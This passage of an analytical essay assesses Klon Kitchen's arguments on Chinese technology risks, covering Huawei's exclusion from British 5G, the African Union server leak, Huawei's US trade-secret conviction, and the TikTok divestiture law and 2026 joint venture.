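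Thorsten Benner, director of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, attacked the plan in the 2020 Foreign Policy article *Britain Knows It's Selling Out Its National Security to Huawei*. He pointed out that 5G moves computing out of the core and towards the antennas, as the government accepted, so banning Huawei from the core protects less than it used to. He also asked which 35 percent of the population would have to rely on Huawei. As Paul and colleagues explained, operators build their networks in large zones, each using one supplier's radios, so a national cap could still leave whole districts dependent on Huawei.

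Benner thought the government's real motive was fear of Chinese retaliation after Brexit. He cited an interview in which China's ambassador warned that excluding Huawei would damage relations. That may have influenced ministers, but there was also a commercial reason. Huawei already supplied much of Britain's 4G equipment, and an operator had to use the same supplier for 4G and 5G at each site. The operator BT expected to spend £500 million over five years to get down to the 35 percent cap.

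Kitchen accepted that excluding Huawei would be expensive and suggested that Britain encourage a telecom supplier of its own, which would have taken many years. Benner pointed to a quicker option, since Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland already made the equipment.

### The reversal of July 2020

The plan lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted Huawei's access to chips made abroad with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. On 14 July the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and must remove what they already had by the end of 2027. He put the cost of that year's restrictions at up to £2 billion and the delay to 5G at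 two to three years.

Kitchen got the result he wanted, but ministers justified it by saying that American sanctions had made Huawei's future equipment harder to check, not by his argument that Chinese law made the data unsafe. Other pressures probably mattered too, including a revolt by Conservative MPs and Beijing's new security law in Hong Kong.

In October 2022 the government turned the plan into legal orders to 35 telecom companies. It gave them until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from their core networks, and BT missed that date for a small part of its network. The deadline for removing Huawei from 5G networks is still the end of 2027. The orders do not require operators to remove all of Huawei's older 4G equipment, but much of it will probably go at the same time because the two generations are linked.

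### The African Union headquarters

In his letter, Kitchen gives one example of Huawei spying through a network. He warns that Britain may find Huawei "siphoning your information" and sending it to the CCP, "just as they did in 2012" at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

China paid for the African Union's headquarters, and a Chinese state company built it. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde*, citing anonymous sources inside the organisation, reported that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. from January 2012 to January 2017. After technicians noticed the traffic, the African Union replaced the servers, and a search found microphones hidden in desks and walls.

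*Le Monde* did not say that Huawei had taken the data. Huawei's role became prominent that July, when the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, showed that the company had supplied the data centre and much of the network. China's ambassador to the African Union called *Le Monde*'s story absurd, and the organisation's chairman, Moussa Faki Mahamat, also rejected it. Huawei said its technology was not the source of any leak. The African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019.

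The denials are weak evidence, since China and the African Union both had diplomatic reasons to play the story down. The detail in *Le Monde*'s account makes it plausible that somebody copied the data. But nobody has published forensic evidence that Huawei did it or knew about it, and Kitchen presented Huawei's involvement to British readers as an established fact. In the same month, *Foreign Policy* mentioned a German report that the United States had shown Germany intelligence proving that Huawei worked with China's security agencies. The United States has not published that intelligence.

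### Trade secrets and the New York verdict

The evidence that Huawei stole technology from competitors is much stronger. Kitchen treats such theft as another way for China to acquire foreign data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) alleges that Huawei launched a formal programme in 2013 that paid employees bonuses for stealing competitors' confidential information. Employees were to post the information on an internal website, or send the most sensitive material by encrypted email to a special address. A "competition management group" allegedly gave monthly bonuses for the most valuable submissions, and regional divisions could win awards twice a year. A separate indictment in Seattle alleged that Huawei's American arm had told its own staff not to take part.

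On 24 November 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, bank fraud and wire fraud. It acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, report that the episodes behind the charges included copied router code and a robotic arm that a Huawei worker took from a competitor's lab to photograph and measure. Huawei's lawyers said prosecutors had built a false story from isolated misconduct in a company of more than 200,000 people. Huawei says it will appeal. Sentencing is scheduled for September 2027, according to Ganglani (2026) in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*.

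The verdict strongly supports the claim that Huawei conspired to steal. It does not show that jurors believed the account of the bonus programme, because they could have convicted on other evidence. It also provides little evidence about the Chinese state. According to Lee (2026), in *VERDICTS*, the judge told prospective jurors that China and the Communist Party were "not on trial".

The allegation closest to network spying concerned Iran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy*, which announced the charges, said that Huawei's unofficial subsidiary there had helped the government watch its own people, including during the 2009 protests in Tehran. If true, this shows that Huawei was willing to help a customer's government with surveillance, which is different from the risk Kitchen warned Britain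 about, that a supplier would spy on its customer for Beijing.

### Whether a supplier's nationality matters

David Fields, a historian at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks Washington is asking the wrong question about Chinese technology. In *Banning Tik Tok Makes the U.S. Less Safe*, published by China Focus, he describes Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to dozens of countries. Its customers trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and used weaknesses in its machines to read customers' messages.

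Fields concludes that a company's nationality is a poor guide to the safety of its equipment. He argues that American officials have little to fear from a Chinese company if they can find hidden back doors, and that equipment from any country may be dangerous if they cannot.

Inspectors can find some back doors and miss others, and some suppliers are more likely than others to install one. The Crypto AG case also supports Kitchen's argument in one respect, because it shows that intelligence services want to control the companies that supply their rivals. Crypto AG's customers were wrong about who controlled the company, and they would have been right to avoid it had they known.

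Kitchen's texts contain no direct answer to Fields. Judging from the letter and the testimony, he would probably reply that nationality matters because it determines which government can give the company orders. That is a good reason to consider Huawei riskier than Ericsson, but a network without Huawei is not necessarily safe. In the Salt Typhoon operation, which became public in 2024, Chinese hackers broke into major American carriers that did not rely on Huawei equipment. Foreign Affairs (2025) took this as a sign that China would get into US networks "by any means necessary". The Wilson Center (2021), a Washington research institute, had already called for a 5G risk assessment that was "not predominantly focused on China and untrusted vendors".

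### Working over Chinese-run networks

Kitchen also planned for the possibility that other countries would buy from Huawei anyway. He told senators in 2019 that Huawei held roughly 30 percent of the world's mobile market and might take up to half of the 5G market. Even if the United States protected its own networks, he said, China would build and manage "the vast majority" of networks elsewhere. He wanted American forces and intelligence agencies to prepare to operate over these Chinese-built networks.

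He called this a "zero-trust" environment, meaning a network that a hostile state owns or runs. Security engineers normally use the term for a system that checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. Both meanings are based on the assumption that the network itself may be unsafe.

Huawei has held its position but has not come close to the 50 percent that Kitchen thought possible. The research firm Omdia estimated the main suppliers' shares of worldwide sales of radio access equipment in 2023 as follows:

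| Supplier | Home country | Approximate share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | China | 31% |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 24% |
| Nokia | Finland | 20% |
| ZTE | China | 14% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 6% |

These figures cover all generations of mobile equipment, so they are not an exact test of a forecast about 5G. Huawei and ZTE together had about 45 percent, but much of that came from China's enormous market. A supplier also doesn't necessarily manage the networks that use its equipment. Kitchen's "vast majority" was therefore far too high, though he described it as a worst case to prepare for. Huawei is still the world's biggest supplier of telecom network equipment (Neumeister 2026, *China's Huawei Technologies faces racketeering trial in New York*). American forces abroad will therefore often have to use networks that contain its products.

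Encryption gives military forces some protection when they use a network they don't control. If a soldier's device encrypts a message before sending it and only the recipient has the key, whoever controls the network cannot read the message. They can still record when the two devices connected and roughly where they were, and they can cut the devices off. Forces therefore also need ways to hide when and where they use the network, and a second route, such as a satellite link.

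This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Kitchen's letter to Britain, which said that technical security would do nothing about Chinese legal demands. Encrypted messages would be as unreadable to an intelligence officer with a legal order as to a hacker. Kitchen could reply that soldiers can follow strict rules that millions of ordinary phone users would not follow. That is a reasonable argument for keeping Huawei out of civilian networks, but it depends on how well people use the safeguards, not on Chinese law.

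## What Kitchen asked the United States to do, and what it did

In November 2019, Kitchen gave senators five recommendations. The first four were about keeping risky technology out of the United States, and the last was to prepare for hostile networks. By March 2022, he wanted the government to remove many Chinese companies from the American market. Congress and federal agencies have since adopted versions of several of his proposals, but many officials and analysts wanted the same things, and there is no evidence that Kitchen influenced the result.

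### From security standards to exclusion

TikTok was one reason for the 2019 hearing. The company declined to send anyone, and the chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, left an empty chair for it. The Bill Walton Show said Congress wanted to hear from Kitchen about the app.

In his written statement, which did not mention TikTok, Kitchen asked the administration to explain its concerns about Chinese technology to companies in detail, and not only in classified briefings. He wanted it to publish the laws and business practices that would disqualify a supplier, so that companies and allies would know the standard in advance. He also wanted it to block foreign products that weakened critical infrastructure or gave hostile states a back door to American data.

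His remaining proposal was that CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, should block investments by foreign companies with a history of making products with "known vulnerabilities". He feared that start-ups would accept poor security in return for quick Chinese money. The fear was reasonable, but the test could not distinguish hostile companies from ordinary ones, because nearly every large software company, including Microsoft and Cisco, has shipped products with known vulnerabilities.

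A Chinese company could at least have tried to meet these standards. Kitchen was less open to such an attempt by early 2021, when he wrote *Translating Chinese Data Assurances* for The Dispatch. He welcomed reports that Joe Biden's new administration was shelving a plan to sell part of TikTok's business to Oracle and Walmart, and took this as a sign that the administration saw TikTok as more than a trade dispute. His conclusion was premature, because in June 2021 Biden revoked Trump's ban on the app, which courts had already blocked, and ordered a general review of foreign apps instead.

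In his March 2022 essay for The Dispatch, Kitchen said the government should remove Huawei, TikTok, the drone maker DJI and "many other companies" until the CCP ended its "coercive and distortive practices". He thought ordinary users could not be expected to judge the risks themselves. Ending those practices was a much harder condition to meet than those of 2019, because a company can fix its software but cannot change the Party's policy. Kitchen did not say which practices had to end or who would decide that they had.

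He also asked American companies to act without waiting for a law. Apple and Google could stop distributing TikTok, and data brokers could refuse to sell to Chinese buyers. He wanted investors to stop funding companies that helped the Chinese military. Because some would not, he also wanted the government to review American investment abroad much as CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States.

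### American AI labs in China

Kitchen also wanted American companies to move their AI research out of China. He and Bill Drexel, then a research assistant at AEI, made this case in *Pull US AI Research Out of China* (Defense One, 2021). They cited a Georgetown University estimate that 10 percent of the AI labs of Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were in China at the end of 2020. They argued that these labs helped Beijing build tools for hacking, surveillance and war.

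Kitchen and Drexel suggested a law requiring technology companies in China to give detailed assurances that the state could not exploit their staff, data or research for hacking or human-rights abuses. They also wanted to bar companies that contract with the Chinese government from working for the US government. That would have forced Microsoft, which had developed a version of Windows for Chinese government use, to choose between the two.

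Their best evidence was that Microsoft's Beijing lab had co-written research in 2018 with a university run by the Chinese military. This shows that the lab cooperated with the military at least once, but it does not establish their broader claim that the CCP has an "open door" to the findings of every AI lab in the country. Closing the labs would have protected few secrets, because the labs published much of their work. In 2015, for example, researchers at the Beijing lab published ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks that AI developers around the world adopted. The stronger argument for closing the labs is that they trained Chinese researchers, though many of those researchers might have gone to work for Chinese companies if the labs had closed.

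No American law has required companies to close these labs, but some have cut back anyway. Wency Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reported that Microsoft had shut an AI lab in Shanghai in early 2025. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Shutters Shanghai Lab In Latest China Pullback*, the lab had supported 258 projects with nearly 100 companies. It also reports that Microsoft offered to relocate 700 to 800 of its staff in China in 2024. Kitchen and Drexel had criticised a different lab, in Beijing.

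### What became policy

Washington went furthest on the proposals that named a particular kind of product or transaction:

| Kitchen's proposal | Later US policy | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep risky foreign equipment out (2019) | The Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment in November 2022, and most new foreign-made drones, including DJI's, in December 2025 | Models that already had approval mostly stayed legal |
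| Remove TikTok (2022) | PAFACA required ByteDance to sell it (April 2024) | TikTok could stay under a new owner |
| Data brokers should refuse Chinese buyers (2022) | Congress restricted such sales in 2024, and the Justice Department in 2025 | Kitchen had asked brokers to refuse voluntarily |
| Review American investment abroad (2022) | Treasury Department rules took effect in January 2025 | The rules ban some deals and require notice of others, without a case-by-case review |

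Congress passed the data-broker law together with PAFACA. It forbids brokers to sell sensitive data on identifiable Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The Justice Department's rule covers other American companies too, and sets a threshold for each kind of data. For example, a company may not sell a Chinese buyer the precise locations of more than 1,000 American phones, or the health records of more than 10,000 Americans. The rule applies even to anonymised data, including the location histories that Kitchen warned about.

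Kitchen expected Chinese buyers to use intermediaries to get around any refusal to sell to them. The Justice Department tried to prevent this by requiring companies that sell such data to other foreign buyers to forbid them, by contract, from reselling it to China. But an American seller has little way of knowing where the data goes after a foreign firm buys it.

The investment rules cover advanced chips, quantum technology and some AI systems. They generally exempt publicly traded shares, so an American fund can still buy stock in a listed Chinese company. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and extended it to supercomputing and hypersonic technology.

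### The TikTok law in court

The House of Representatives passed the first version of PAFACA by 352 votes to 65 on 13 March 2024 (Miller 2024, *US House of Representatives Overwhelmingly Passes Bill Aimed at TikTok*). Kitchen discussed it on MSNBC three days later, according to a list of his work from George Mason University. The first version gave ByteDance about six months to sell TikTok. The April version gave it 270 days and let the president grant one extension (Maryland Matters, *U.S. House tries anew to force sale or ban for TikTok*). If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving TikTok, as Kitchen had asked Apple and Google to do voluntarily, or face fines of up to $5,000 per user.

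Meyer (2024), in *The latest U.S. TikTok ban attempt faces the same issues as before*, expected free speech to be one of the main obstacles to a ban. A ban would take away an app that some 170 million Americans used to speak and listen. TikTok and a group of its users sued on free speech grounds.

On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. Because the government's concern about data had nothing to do with what users said, the Court did not apply its strictest test. It asked whether the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It found that keeping China from collecting data on tens of millions of Americans was an important interest, and that the law was narrow enough because TikTok could continue under a new owner.

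TikTok argued that Beijing was unlikely to order it to hand over data. The Court replied that the government could act on a reasonable prediction without waiting for proof. TikTok also complained that Congress had ignored other companies that collect similar data, and the Court answered that Congress did not have to deal with the whole problem at once.

This supports Kitchen's claim that Beijing can order ByteDance to hand over data, but the Court did not have to decide whether Beijing already had the data. The ruling also concerned only TikTok, so it does not mean that the government could remove any Chinese app. An order to remove an app because of the opinions expressed on it would face a much stricter test.

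When the deadline came two days later, ByteDance briefly took TikTok offline (Fortune, 2026). Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then extended the delay four times. PAFACA allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and required a binding agreement to sell, which ByteDance did not have that January. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores in February after the attorney general assured them they would not be penalised.

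The delays let TikTok keep collecting data under the same owner for another year. That makes it harder to believe that the government saw the data risk as urgent, though it doesn't show that the risk was imaginary.

### The 2026 venture and the "digital doorway"

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Tech Brew's *TikTok gets a red, white and blue coat of paint* (2026) valued the deal at $14 billion. Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15 percent of a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which PAFACA treats a company as foreign-controlled. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1 percent, according to the memo described in Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025).

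The new arrangement resembles the one whose shelving Kitchen had welcomed five years earlier, though ByteDance gave up considerably more:

| | Oracle–Walmart plan, 2020 | Joint venture, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance's share | About 80% | 19.9% |
| American users' data | In Oracle's cloud | In Oracle's cloud |
| Recommendation algorithm | Stays with ByteDance | The venture licenses it from ByteDance and retrains it on American data |
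| Source code | Oracle may inspect it | ByteDance keeps control of it; the venture reviews it with Oracle's help |

Kitchen has made no known public statement about the venture, and his last traceable comment on TikTok is the MSNBC interview of March 2024. His view of the venture can therefore only be inferred from what he wrote in 2021. He has continued to write about China. *Our AI Race with China* (Rosen, 2026) quotes a recent article in which he urges Washington to hold governments responsible for cyberattacks launched from their territory, even when those governments blame independent criminals.

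The result of Kitchen's "digital doorway" test depends on whether anyone who answers to ByteDance still needs American users' data to do their job. Oracle's servers and ByteDance's smaller stake do very little to settle that.

The video feed may no longer require ByteDance to see user data. The venture's announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, says the venture will retrain, test and update the algorithm itself, inside Oracle's cloud. If the venture's engineers can also find and fix faults, ByteDance can send them new code without seeing any user data in return. But that code could contain a backdoor. The venture promises continuous review, but FDD's *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026) points out that earlier audits stalled because there was so much code to check.

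Chinese access to Americans' data is more likely to continue through the commercial business. TikTok's global company, which ByteDance still owns, keeps control of advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the United States. If a woman in Ohio watches several videos about pregnancy and then buys vitamins through the app's shop, the shop needs her name, address and order, and an advertiser would pay to reach her because of what she watched. The announcement does not say how much of this information the global company's staff can see, or whether any of them work in China. The global company also remains in charge of connecting the American app to the rest of TikTok, so that users in different countries can see each other's videos.

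The venture has therefore reduced the CCP's possible access through TikTok but has not shown that this access has ended. Kitchen's 2022 position was stricter than his own test, and the venture would not meet that position regardless of its technical safeguards, because the CCP has not changed its practices.

Other assessments differ depending on which part of the business they emphasise. Caixin's *With U.S. Deal Done, TikTok Merchants and ByteDance Face New Challenges* (2025) says the deal forces ByteDance to give up control of data and algorithms. Asia Tech Review's *TikTok US deal looks like a major win for ByteDance* stresses that ByteDance keeps the source code and the shopping business. Caixin is more accurate about who runs the video feed, and Asia Tech Review about who owns the technology and earns money from it.

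FDD also argues that the deal probably breaks PAFACA, which forbids cooperation with ByteDance on "the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". A licence for that algorithm does look like cooperation. But Trump formally declared in September 2025 that the deal met the law's requirements, and the law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so a court may never rule on the question.

### Would a privacy law work better?

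Many critics of the TikTok law say that Congress should have limited the data every company collects. The American Privacy Rights Act, a bill proposed in April 2024, would have done this through data minimisation, which lets a company collect only what it needs to provide its service. ComplexDiscovery's *The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* quotes Kitchen as warning that strict rules on minimisation and consent "could limit the data available for developing new technologies", just as new AI models needed more of it.

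He seems to have had a similar worry about Europe's technology rules. He wrote several pieces about them in 2023 and 2024, including *EU Risks US Vulnerabilities in Tech Race With China* in June 2023.

This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 warning about data brokers. Chinese buyers and hackers cannot obtain data that nobody has collected. Kitchen could reply that American companies need data to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. But much of what brokers sell, such as the daily movements of individual phones, has little to do with training AI models, and Congress could restrict that data without restricting the rest.

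A privacy law would not replace the measures against ByteDance, though. TikTok needs to know what people watch to recommend videos, so it could lawfully hold that information even under strict data-minimisation rules, and Beijing could still order ByteDance to hand over whatever its staff could access. The United States could adopt both remedies, since they deal with different risks.

The 2024 bill failed. R Street Institute's *Congress Has a Fresh Chance to Pass a Comprehensive Data Privacy Law* attributes the failure to disputes over state laws, AI rules and individuals' right to sue. The institute prefers a newer bill, the SECURE Data Act. The privacy group EPIC opposes that bill as too permissive. EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* argues that the bill does too little to stop companies from selling sensitive data.

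### Retaliation and consistency

Kitchen's answer to the cost of excluding Chinese companies was "Yes, this will be disruptive—blame Beijing." This answer assigns blame without estimating the cost or identifying who would pay it. China has several ways to respond. In August 2020, weeks after Trump first moved against TikTok, it put recommendation algorithms under export control, which gave it a veto over any sale that included TikTok's. This probably helps explain why the 2026 venture licenses the algorithm instead of owning it. In May 2023, Beijing told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying chips from Micron, an American company, citing security risks much as Washington had with Huawei.

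Kitchen also predicted that exclusion offered the best chance of changing Beijing's behaviour. So far there is little sign of such a change, as China has kept its National Intelligence Law and expanded its own export controls. He could fairly say that Washington never tried the broad exclusion he had in mind, but that would also have given Beijing more reason to retaliate.

Kitchen himself wrote in early 2021 that the concerns about TikTok applied to "virtually every other Chinese company", and that more than 280 of them were listed on American stock exchanges. If TikTok is objectionable because its owner must obey the CCP, it is hard to see why the others should stay listed.

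The task is easier than the number makes it look, because a listing means that a company raises money from American investors, not that it holds Americans' data. A Chinese chain of private schools listed in New York may hold no data on anyone in the United States, while an unlisted company such as ByteDance or Huawei may have access to a great deal. Washington could apply a consistent rule based on what American data or equipment a company can reach, and deal with stock listings in a separate policy. That rule would be much narrower than the exclusion Kitchen proposed in 2022.

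The government has mostly acted on one company or product at a time. PAFACA names ByteDance and TikTok, and lets the president add other apps. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, the first restrictions came largely from individual states and agencies. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* counted at least 17 states with some form of government ban. These bans mostly cover official devices and networks, so state employees can usually still use DeepSeek on their personal phones at home.
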